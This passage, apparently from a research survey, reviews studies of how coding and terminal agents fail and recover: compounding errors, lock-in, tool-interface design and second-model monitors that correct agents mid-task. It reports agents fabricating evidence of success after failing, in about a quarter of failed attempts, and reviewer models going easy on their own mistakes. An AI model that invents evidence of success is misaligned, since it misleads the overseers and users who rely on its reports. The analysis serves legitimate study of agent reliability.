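The strict measure allows no recovery, so the formula with r = 0 should predict its results. Cuadron and Gupta calculated each model's average chance of a first failure per request and compounded it over 20 requests. The table shows results for three of the ten models on their first attempt at each chain.

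| Model | Predicted without recovery | Strict completion | Final completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 55.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% | 36.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 27.5% | 38.2% |

The prediction was within three points for all ten models. Final completion is higher because agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes by accident or while working on something else. Solving the formula for r gives values between about 0.17 and 0.32 across the ten models, far below the 0.8 in the earlier example. This agrees with a direct count, in which agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of failed tests.

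Requests differ in difficulty despite the good fit. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains and all ten succeeded on 46. If models failed independently, there would probably be fewer than one chain of each kind. The chains still free of errors near the end are therefore mostly easy ones. Since the failure rate among them is no lower than at the start, requests probably get harder as a chain goes on.

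The requests are also not independent. A request fails about twice as often when the repository already contains an undetected mistake. This is partly because difficult requests tend to follow one another, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' own working code. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent never sees its earlier answers, which rules out the effect that Sinha and colleagues found. The mistake affects later requests through the code. When an agent's earlier work had passed the hidden tests, it was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code.

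The agents had feedback from tests, which they ran before 97% of their submissions. But submissions that followed a passing test run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The agents were testing what they had written, which wasn't always what the request required. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature and saw in the project's history that the feature was only one commit old. It concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve and redesigned the feature, which broke two hidden tests from request 8 of the same chain.

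A second model examined doubtful cases and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or contradicted it. Checking by the agents would not have prevented these failures.

Cuadron and Gupta also had each model review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Seven models approved most of the wrong code, and the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. Those three also accepted 68 to 82% of their own mistakes, compared with 37 to 52% of other models' mistakes. The test was hard because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it.

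Outside information helped more. When agents were told that a request had failed verification and got one round to repair it, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also broke working tests in 3 to 9% more of the chains. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its failures when told only that verification had failed, and 45% when told which tests had failed.

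A more elaborate harness did not have this effect. Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 chains in Codex, the OpenHands SDK and pi. None of the 12 combinations completed more chains than the same model in mini-SWE-agent, and the differences ranged from 0 to −29 points. With so few chains, seven of the 12 differences could be due to chance. When a model failed a chain in both mini-SWE-agent and one of the other harnesses, it first failed at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. All four harnesses let the model run commands, and none gave it the hidden tests, so the comparison covers only what a harness adds beyond a shell.

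## When an error can still be corrected, and what successful recovery looks like

In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of failed tests. Bin and colleagues report that between 67.0% and 85.5% of an agent's attempts to recover from a failure succeeded, depending on the benchmark. These findings are compatible because they concern different errors. Cuadron and Gupta's agents never saw the hidden tests they had failed, whereas Bin and colleagues counted only visible failures that the agent then tried to fix.

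### Kinds of recovery

Recovery means a later action that resolves an error or gets the task past it. Bin and colleagues exclude unrelated commands that happen to succeed. They also treat checks separately, since a test can show that an error remains without doing anything about it. They sort recoveries into seven types. The examples below again use the training script that crashes on its misnumbered ninth data file.

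| Type of recovery | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameter fix | Relaunch the script with a longer time limit after the harness stops it at 30 minutes |
| Dependency fix | Install a library that the script needs |
| Path fix | Point the script to the folder that actually holds the data |
| Code fix | Make the script subtract 1 from the category numbers in the ninth file |
| Workaround | Skip the ninth file and train on the other 39 |
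| Rollback | Restore the last good version of `train.py` after an edit has made things worse |
| Change of strategy | Stop patching the script and first convert all 40 files to one checked format |

A retry repeats the failed action unchanged and doesn't fall under any of the seven types. It can work if the cause was temporary, such as a lost network connection, but in the example it would run for another 11 minutes and hit the same crash.

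A workaround leaves the cause in place. Skipping the ninth file would count as a successful recovery because the script then finishes, but the attempt would still fail if the task required all 40 files. A rollback removes only errors the agent itself introduced, so the original bug remains.

A change of strategy is a recovery only if the new approach gets further than the old one. In one of Bin and colleagues' examples, an agent had to set up the monitoring software Prometheus. It switched between changing download settings, adjusting timeouts and clearing a locked cache, but the downloads kept failing. Only 18.8% of its recovery attempts succeeded, and it never finished the task.

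### How often agents recover

Bin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent on four benchmarks. They used fixed rules to flag possible failures in the record of each attempt. The same model then read the two steps before each failure and the eight after it, and judged whether the agent had tried to recover and whether it had succeeded.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Pass rate | Recovery attempts that succeeded |
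|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Varied command-line work | 241 | 52.6% | 79.9% |
| SetupBench | Setting up development environments | 93 | 59.1% | 85.5% |
| LongCLI-Bench | Long programming tasks | 21 | 23.8% | 67.8% |
| BashArena | Administration with high privileges | 640 | 41.8% | 67.0% |

These rates overstate how well the agent copes with errors in general, because they leave out every failure the agent ignored and every error with no visible sign. The judge may also have been lenient towards a copy of itself, and people checked only a sample of its labels.

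A high recovery rate does not guarantee a finished task either, because one unresolved failure can be enough to fail it. On Terminal-Bench, an agent installing a Python library failed the task even though 41.4% of its recovery attempts succeeded, while another agent removing secret keys from a repository passed with 40.0%. In a BashArena attempt, the agent damaged libc, a library that nearly every Linux program needs. This broke the shell, the only tool the agent could have used for the repair, and only 5.8% of its recovery attempts succeeded.

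Recovery rates are much lower in studies that also count errors that no command reports. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a method for training terminal agents to recover, and sorts their errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into five types, including bad plans and inadequate checks. Even after this training, the agent recovered from at most 32% of the errors of each type except misuse of commands.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, counting an agent as recovered from its first mistake only if it went on to solve the whole task. Across 2,518 attempts, agents recovered 30.5% of the time and never noticed the mistake 38.5% of the time. The recovery rate was 72% on software repair tasks but only 19% on terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since failing tests often expose mistakes that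 a repair agent misses in its own reasoning. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways too, and the paper describes this comparison as directional because it rests on smaller samples.

### Three moments in a failed attempt

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how long an agent has to correct a mistake, which a recovery rate does not show. The study collected 3,843 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks by seven models in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2), then kept 89 tasks with nearly complete data from all 21 model-harness combinations. The remaining 1,794 attempts, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed, contain more than 63,000 steps.

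Three of the models were proprietary (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and four had downloadable weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). All seven date from 2025 and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the harness. Rahman and colleagues report a pass rate of 81.8% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The task sets may differ, but current models probably make fewer of the mistakes described below.

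Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed attempt, and two people then reviewed the whole record and settled the final labels. They marked three moments:

- **The decisive error** is the error that, in hindsight, determines that the attempt fails. Its median position was step 7.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent makes no successful correction. Its median position was around step 12.
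- **The first visible sign** is the first output that reveals the error. Its median position was around step 16, among attempts that had such a sign.

The median failed attempt lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

The median window for correction, from the decisive error to lock-in, was one step, even though the median decisive error and the median lock-in are five steps apart. Both figures can be true because the windows varied so much. The agent had no step in which to correct the error in 39.1% of failed attempts and more than ten steps in 239 attempts (20%), so the one-step median describes most individual attempts poorly.

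"Unrecoverable" also has a narrow meaning here. Zhao and colleagues never saw the agent recover after lock-in, but they don't claim that recovery was impossible.

### A directory change that did nothing

In one attempt, GPT-5, using Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it searched for the repository and used `cd` to enter the folder it expected to find. The command printed nothing, and the agent took that as success, but it was still in the starting directory, `/app`. Zhao and colleagues mark this as the decisive error.

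The paper describes the `cd` as having silently failed, but it may have technically succeeded. The agent's command passed the search result to `dirname`, which extracts the folder from a path. If the search finds nothing, `dirname` returns a dot, which means the current directory, so `cd .` stays there and exits with code 0. In that case, even a harness that reported every exit code would not have revealed the error. The agent could have caught it by running `pwd`, which prints the current directory.

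The lock-in happened at step 6, when the agent ran two git commands, again without visible output, and began to build the site. Git normally prints an error outside a repository, so either the published record is abridged or the harness failed to capture the message. The agent then wrote every page in `/app`. The first visible sign of the problem came at step 23, when `git add -A` reported that the directory was not a git repository.

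Even then, the agent could presumably have moved the finished pages into a repository with a few commands. At the step 6 lock-in, the agent stopped questioning its assumption, but the damage was not yet permanent.

### A missing program mistaken for missing permission

In another attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-SWE-agent received an error message but misread it. The task was to create a shared directory, `/srv/shared`, with certain access rights. The agent first ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, where `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights. The shell returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that `sudo` was not installed.

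The agent took this to mean that it lacked administrator rights. It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds, so the second message implied that the directory now existed. But the agent concluded that it could not create the directory, and eventually built the whole structure in the wrong place, its home folder.

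A listing at the end showed that `root`, the administrator account, owned the new directory. So the agent almost certainly had full rights from the start and only needed to leave out `sudo`.

### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each decisive error.

| Group | Cause | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
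| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of ability (32.8%) | Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
| Environment and other (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

They conclude that agents more often misuse information than lack the ability to solve the task. Only one cause in the table, continuing despite contrary evidence, is clearly a case of ignoring evidence, and it accounts for 4.1% of failures. Adding misread output and neglected requirements, which also concern text the model had already received, brings the total to 23.4%, so the table doesn't support the stronger claim that agents fail mainly by ignoring evidence.

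False premises and premature actions make up another 34.4%, and in many of these cases the agent would have had to look for the evidence first. In the website example, nothing on the screen contradicted the agent's belief at step 2, so the agent needed an additional check rather than a closer reading of existing output. The categories also overlap. Zhao and colleagues classify the `sudo` case as a false premise, though "misreading output" would fit just as well.

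*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers more support for the idea that agents ignore evidence. The study examined 95 failed attempts by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 72% of these, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, the model that labeled the attempts could read each one to its end, which makes early warnings easier to recognize. The study also had no successful attempts for comparison, and those may contain plenty of evidence that agents ignored too.

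### What successful attempts did differently

In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful attempts recovered from at least one error. This is not a recovery rate, because it leaves out the failed attempts. About 433 successful attempts and all 1,184 failed ones contained an error, so about 27% of attempts with an error succeeded. That is close to Rahman and colleagues' 30.5%, but the two results are not independent, because both studies drew on the same public collection of attempts.

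Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful attempts (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents reacted to at least one signal in 92% of successful attempts and in only 37% of failed ones.

Part of this gap comes from how Zhao and colleagues measured it. In failed attempts, they counted only responses before lock-in, but the first sign of the decisive error often appeared after lock-in. Successful attempts have no lock-in, so the agent had until the end to respond. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but a fair comparison would give both groups the same number of steps after each signal.

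Successful recoveries were also shorter, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should stop repairing once it has exceeded the usual length of a successful recovery, but the figures don't show that this would help. Difficult errors probably take longer to fix and are less likely to be fixed at all. Half of the successful recoveries took at least 5 steps, and a strict limit would cut some of them off. When a repair runs long, it is better for the agent to recheck its diagnosis than to give up.

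### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of failed attempts ended soon after lock-in. In the rest, the agent kept working, and Zhao and colleagues count all those later steps as wasted.

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed attempts | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
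| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Wrong diagnoses wasted the most steps. An agent that repairs the wrong problem has detected a failure and makes changes that each look reasonable, so it may appear to be making progress. An agent that repeats one approach is easier to catch, because a harness can compare its commands. However, lock-in is visible only in hindsight, so the agent could not have identified the wasted steps during the run.

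Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed attempts, including attempts in which fabrication was not the main behavior. This is one reason for a harness to check results itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause, because 84% of it began at or after lock-in. The timing alone cannot establish this. The median fabrication began exactly at the lock-in step, and an agent that invents a successful result has no reason to keep looking for the error, so the fabrication may itself end the chance of recovery.

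### Testing the labels by restarting the agent

Zhao and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely on the three moments, but both worked from the same draft by Claude, which may have steered them towards the same answers. Their agreement also does not show that the marked error caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues more generally that reading a finished record cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. Telling them apart requires restoring the agent to an earlier state and letting it continue.

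Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by the model Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. They rebuilt the state of the container at various steps and let the agent continue from each one, usually 8 to 32 times. The share of successful continuations estimates V(t), the probability that the agent will still succeed after step t with the steps it has left. The loss at step t is

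V(t − 1) − V(t).

V is the share of continuations from a given step that succeed. In a failed attempt, it starts at the agent's normal pass rate for the task and ends at 0, so the drops in V add up to that pass rate. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. In one attempt, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. Before this search, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none did.

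Shen and colleagues then had four models read the records and mark the first mistake, following Rahman and colleagues' rules. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. A human annotator did not do clearly better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human labels that Shen and colleagues tested. They did not test Zhao and colleagues' labels, which people produced under different rules but also by reading the record in hindsight.

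Many failures may have no decisive error. In 30 of the 47 attempts, no single step accounted for half of the loss, and the agent's chance of success fell gradually. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless marked a decisive error in all 1,184 of theirs. Some of those attempts may have been on tasks that the model could never solve, so no error could have decided the outcome. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tasks that the agent passed in two to six of eight attempts.

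The finding that failures begin early holds up better. The largest loss came at a median of 28% of the way through an attempt, close to the one quarter that Zhao and colleagues reported. In 35 of 47 cases it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the agent had usually gone wrong while it was still reading the code.

The window for correction looks longer in this experiment. Shen and colleagues define a point of no return as the step from which they are fairly confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the decisive step, compared with Zhao and colleagues' window of one step. The agents and tasks differ, but one reason may be that repeated continuations reveal recoveries the agent could have made, which can't be seen in a single record of what it did.

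A model may still be able to complete a task after a failed attempt. For 30 of the failed attempts, Shen and colleagues identified a step at which starting over looked better than continuing. Fresh attempts limited to the remaining steps succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

Another test is whether the correct solution would still work if someone supplied it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applied the known repair after each step of coding attempts and reran the tests. The recoverable share was 7.6%, compared with 87.4% on a set of telecom tasks. A second way of interpreting the repair gave a very different figure for the coding agent, so the result depends heavily on the definition of "recoverable".

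### Spotting a lost attempt in time

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could recognize lock-in without knowing how the attempt ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 attempts, half of which failed, and judged whether each was already past lock-in. Of its alarms, 82% were correct, but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases past lock-in. It flagged only 3.7 to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

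If most failures came from ignoring obvious evidence, a second reader should have noticed more of them. But judging that an attempt is beyond saving is harder than noticing an error. The test's design also partly explains the low rate of early warnings. The monitor had to say whether lock-in had already happened, so an alarm before that point counted as a mistake even if the agent had already gone wrong.

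Giving the monitor the task's main requirements as well as its name raised the share of cases past lock-in that it caught from 18.2% to 28.8%. Detection improved most for neglected requirements, from 3% to 22%, and only from 38% to 42% for obstacles in the environment. An obstacle usually produces an error message, but every command can work normally when a requirement is neglected, so the monitor had to compare the work with the task to detect the problem.

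## How tools and error messages shape the next attempt

An error message helps an agent recover only if it contains the information the model needs to choose a better action. The harness has some control over this because it determines which actions are available and can add to the returned text.

The tool interface is the set of actions available to the agent. It includes each tool's name, arguments and description, which the model receives with every request. The interface affects which mistakes the agent can make, and the observation (the output a tool returns) affects what the agent does after a mistake.

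### What makes an error message usable

After a failure, the model needs to know what went wrong, where it happened, what state the failed action left behind and what it could do instead. Many error messages cover only the first two. In the earlier example of the training script, `ValueError: label 10 outside 0-9 in part_09.csv` gives the cause and the file, but not whether the script saved a partly trained model before it crashed, which matters for the relaunch. A fuller message could save the agent several steps of inspection by adding that eight files loaded correctly, that the script saved nothing, and that the categories in the ninth file run from 1 to 10.

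Three observations from earlier examples differ in how far they lead the model towards the truth.

| Observation | What the model may conclude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `ValueError: label 10 outside 0-9 in part_09.csv` | The ninth file contains an invalid category | The ninth file contains an invalid category |
| No output after `cd` | The agent is now in the repository | The agent is still in `/app` |
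| `RuntimeError: no batch received for 60 s` | Loading the data takes too long | The loading part crashed a minute earlier |

Empty output is ambiguous because many shell commands print nothing when they succeed. SWE-agent, the 2024 harness, replaced it with a message stating that the command had run successfully without output. The agent could then rule out lost output, but the message would have made the `cd` mistake even harder to notice, since the command probably did run without an error. SWE-agent also printed the current directory after every command, which would have exposed the mistake immediately.

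The `RuntimeError` is accurate but describes a consequence of the failure. A harness can't easily correct such a message because it has no information about how the parts of the program depend on each other. It can only make sure the model can find the earlier line.

A tool can more easily suggest a next action when it can identify what went wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose tool descriptions list possible errors, often with remedies. For instance, if the model tries to read a directory as a file, the error suggests the tool that lists directories. Such hints probably influence the model, since agents in the *TurnCost* study narrowed their query more often when a truncation notice suggested how. But a wrong hint could do harm. If the `RuntimeError` above recommended a longer waiting limit, the agent would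 be more likely to spend another 20 minutes on a run that cannot succeed.

### Checks around each action

The harness by Fan and colleagues has several mechanisms that help an agent recover. All of them were on in every experiment, so the study describes them but does not measure what each one contributes.

When a tool fails, the harness catches the error and returns it to the model as an observation, so a bad call doesn't crash the loop. The harness marks any shell command that exits with a nonzero code as an error. A search that finds nothing is therefore marked as an error if the model ran `grep` in the shell, but treated as normal if it used the harness's own search tool.

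Before an edit, the harness checks that the agent has read the whole file in the current session. It also compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its content, with the hash from the last reading, and refuses the edit if something else has changed the file since. Such a check would also have exposed the outside changes in the overnight autoresearch session.

This protection also causes errors. If the agent changes a file through the shell, the harness treats that as an outside change, and the agent has to read the file again before it can use the editing tool. The agent also has to read the whole file, but the reading tool returns only 2,000 lines by default, so the agent must raise that limit before it can edit a longer file.

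After the model edits a Python file, the harness runs a fast code checker and appends its findings to the result of the edit. The model sees syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports before it runs any tests. In the training example, the checker would catch a misspelled variable in code that the script reaches only after 40 minutes, but not the misnumbered data file.

The 2024 SWE-agent paper tested a similar check in isolation. The agent's editing command rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error, and showed the model the error and the affected code. With GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks, the pass rate was 18.0% with the check and 15.0% without it. The difference is nine tasks, so chance may explain some of it. The paper also reports that agents that started editing eventually made a valid edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Part of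 this drop is probably because difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time.

SWE-agent discards a faulty edit, whereas the harness by Fan and colleagues keeps it and reports the fault. Discarding faulty edits keeps the file valid, but it prevents the agent from making a large change through a series of edits that temporarily break the file.

The last mechanism detects a stuck agent by counting consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments. After five identical failing calls, the harness inserts a reminder to read the error and try something else. After eight, it ends the attempt. If the five calls did not fail, the harness instead reminds the model that it already has the result and should move on.

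Counting identical commands in a row takes almost no compute, since it needs no second model, but it catches only the simplest loops. Changing one character resets the count. The agent that failed to install Prometheus kept varying its commands, so it would probably never have triggered this check.

The rule can also misfire when an agent has good reason to repeat a command. If the agent checks on a long run with `tail -n 20 train.log`, each call may return new lines, but after the fifth the harness returns a message stating that the model already has this result. The effect is worse when the agent keeps testing the connection to a slow server, because eight quick failures end the attempt even if the server would have been ready a moment later.

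### A shell alone or a set of tools

Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files change how the model expresses an action and what it gets back. They add no new abilities, since a shell can already do all three.

In SWE-agent's tests, GPT-4 Turbo passed 18.0% of the 300 tasks with the full interface and 11.0% with a shell alone. Showing 100 lines of a file at a time worked better than showing 30 lines (14.3%) or the whole file (12.7%). With a search tool that showed one match at a time, the agent passed 12.0% of tasks, fewer than the 15.7% it passed with no search tool, because it tended to step through every match.

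Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. In one condition, the model had a shell and seven other tools, which read, write and edit files, list directories, find files by name, search their contents and fetch web pages. In the other, it had to do this work through the shell. Both conditions used the same planning tool, the same method of managing the history and a context window of 128,000 tokens. The researchers tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, with one attempt per task. The table gives pass rates, with the average cost per task in parentheses.

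| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
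| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The smallest Nemotron clearly needed the predefined tools, while the largest did better with only a shell. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest model's gain was statistically significant, and its cost fell by more than half. It made 32% fewer tool calls because it did more in each command. Its largest edit in a typical attempt grew from 18 to 54 lines, and it went back to previously edited files 1.5 times per task, down from 4.6.

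Removing the tools lowered Mistral's score by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but raised it by almost seven on Terminal-Bench. The loss is clear, but the gain amounts to six of 89 tasks and wasn't statistically significant. The largest Nemotron's gain of five tasks wasn't significant either. Mistral's shell-only attempts on Terminal-Bench also cost more than its attempts with the tools, so a shell isn't always the cheaper choice for a capable model.

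A plausible explanation is that Mistral relied less on the shell in SWE-bench Verified than in Terminal-Bench, so losing its other tools disrupted it much more in SWE-bench Verified. When it had every tool, it used the shell for 40.4% of its actions on SWE-bench Verified and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench. When it had only the shell, it ended 32.8% of its SWE-bench Verified attempts without editing any source code, compared with 1.2% when it had every tool.

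The experiment changed the model's instructions as well as the number of tools, and edits made through the shell bypass the check for unread files and the automatic diagnostics. The largest Nemotron did better without the diagnostics, but this doesn't show that they were useless, since the benefit of writing larger commands may have outweighed the harm of losing them.

### Six ways to offer the same abilities

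Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six interfaces that they designed to give the model nearly the same abilities:

- a shell alone
- a shell plus small tools that search, view, replace text and create files
- a shell plus a search assistant that takes questions in ordinary language
- blocks of Python code instead of tool calls
- a shell plus a list for recording hypotheses
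- a shell plus a notepad

Three models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made ten attempts at each of 65 repair tasks with every interface, or 11,700 attempts in total. Pass rates were broadly similar across the interfaces. The small tools did make success more consistent, meaning that a model was more likely to solve the same task every time. The study measures this with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n attempts passed, the estimate for that task is

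C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With ten attempts and k = 9, a task counts 1 if all ten passed, 0.1 if nine passed and 0 otherwise.

By this measure, the small tools raised Qwen's average from 0.020 to 0.094, the 4.7-fold improvement that Xu and colleagues report in their summary. Over 65 tasks, that is equivalent to Qwen always solving about six tasks instead of about one. When the researchers tripled the number of attempts, the tools raised the average roughly threefold, from 0.027 to 0.087. The effect on Qwen appears to be real, but the 4.7-fold figure depends on very few tasks. Kimi and Sonnet improved only slightly.

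The gain may come from fewer errors in using the tools. With only a shell, Qwen made 3.11 of these errors per attempt, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. The small tools changed Qwen's errors as follows.

| Qwen's errors per attempt | Shell alone | With small tools |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that broke the program | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Malformed commands | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Wrong file, folder or other target | 0.52 | 0.97 |

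The increase in wrong targets may be a good sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small tools reject mistakes that a shell would silently accept. A common example is `sed -i 's/old/new/' train.py`, which changes nothing, prints nothing and exits with code 0 if the old text isn't in the file. A replacement tool that reports "text not found" adds an error to the count, but its message shows the model that the edit didn't happen.

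The small tools also cut Qwen's input tokens by 32% but raised Kimi's and Sonnet's by 20%. Kimi and Sonnet often combined several operations in one shell command, and the small tools made them split that work into separate steps. This fits the Nemotron results, in which the weakest model gained most from predefined tools and the strongest worked more cheaply without them.

Python blocks reduced the number of steps for all three models, in Qwen's case from 77 to 46, because one block can search, edit and run code. Sonnet also got feedback sooner. With a shell, it often rewrote the same file several times before running it, and it did this much less often when editing and running happened in the same step. But Qwen became even less consistent with Python, and its pass^9 fell from 0.020 to 0.002.

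The search assistant led agents to more relevant files, but also to more irrelevant ones, and had little effect on how much their final repairs varied. The notepad and the hypothesis list changed little. Most agents recorded one hypothesis or none, so having a place to write down competing diagnoses did not lead them to consider any.

### Calling a tool that does not exist

Qwen passed about as many tasks with only a shell as with small predefined tools, but the smallest Nemotron lost more than half of its successes when it had only the shell. One reason is that Nemotron kept calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after such a call, and the average attempt shrank from 71 steps to 15. Fan and colleagues attribute this to habits the model acquired in training.

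The low score may therefore reflect how the harness handles an unknown tool name as much as the model's skill with a shell. If the harness had returned a list of the available tools after each of these calls, some of the attempts might have continued.

A case in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a list would have helped some models more than others. Goose, a harness in the study, offers a shell and a tool for reading images, but no separate tool for reading text files. In 261 inspected attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B called unavailable tools 69 times in Goose, and 68 of those calls were for `read` or `read_file`. It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a reading tool.

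DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the same mistake in Goose, received the list of available tools and switched to the shell. Qwen often picked the wrong tool from those available, and used the image reader on text files 273 times. In one attempt, it worked out that it was using the image reader with an incomplete file name, then repeated both mistakes in its next calls. Qwen had understood the error in that attempt, so a clearer message would probably not have helped.

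Qwen usually found a workaround. In a separate sample, 40 of its 41 tool errors in Goose were labeled as recovered. But it averaged only 25.9 points in Goose, compared with 65.1 in OpenCode. The missing reading tool can't explain most of that gap, because Qwen tried to call it on only 33 tasks.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna label errors in 5,600 attempts by ten models in seven harnesses. Agents recovered completely from 655 of 729 tool errors (89.8%). Recovery here means that the agent corrected the call, whether or not it finished the task.

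Tool errors are also a poor predictor of how an attempt will end. Of the 694 attempts with at least one such error, 28% earned full credit, compared with 25% of the whole sample. Because the researchers chose the sample so that a quarter of the attempts had full credit, neither figure describes the benchmark as a whole. Still, a visible error that the agent can correct in the next step seems to be a minor problem for most of these models.

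### Correcting an agent while it works

Mistakes that no tool reports need a different kind of feedback. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that monitors the coding agents in its developers' editor. At regular intervals (every five steps in one experiment), a second model reads the record so far and checks whether the agent has departed from the user's instructions, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly. A classifier had found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 42,800 earlier sessions.

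When the second model detects a problem, the harness adds a correction to the conversation that is hidden from the user. In one case, an agent called the shell with the wrong arguments while trying to run tests, and the correction was to run `activate.sh` first. Because the second model reads the record in context, it can also recognize loops of similar but not identical commands, which the count of repeated calls misses.

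The agent doesn't wait for the second model's verdict. This avoids delays, but a correction sometimes arrives after the agent has solved the problem.

Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 91% of sessions with one correction and 79% of those with several. A judge model counted a recovery if the problem stopped and the agent made clear progress within the next 15 steps. When people checked a few dozen of these verdicts, about one in seven of the claimed recoveries was wrong.

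The 91% recovery rate also overstates how well the corrections worked, because the researchers grouped sessions with one correction separately from those with more. If the first correction fails, the system often detects the problem again and sends another, which moves the session into the second group. Across both groups, the rate was 85%, and even that includes agents that would have recovered without help.

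Comparisons with a control group measure the benefit better. In one experiment, the system monitored all the agents but corrected only some of them. It found a problem in 15.1% of its checks on the corrected agents, compared with 18.6% for the others. In a separate 15-day trial on live traffic, corrections reduced the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07%. Token use per session fell by 5.3%, and developers had to step in 4.2% less often. These improvements are statistically significant but much smaller than a recovery rate of 91% suggests, and none of them shows whether agents completed more tasks.

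Some agents in the study did not recover. In 37% of those cases the agent ignored the correction, and in 22% it stopped working too early. Another 19% involved faults in the editor or the tools, which advice to the agent could not fix. In the rest, the agent faced a difficult merge conflict, where two sets of changes to the same code clash, or misjudged its own situation.

### Diagnosing a failed attempt before the next one

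When a whole attempt fails, the harness can start a new one and tell the agent what went wrong. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system built to do this. The researchers tested it on 257 failed first attempts: 102 software repairs from SWE-bench, 106 office workflows and 49 faults in cloud services.

Two engineers first determined why each attempt had failed, without seeing PROBE's output.

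| Cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
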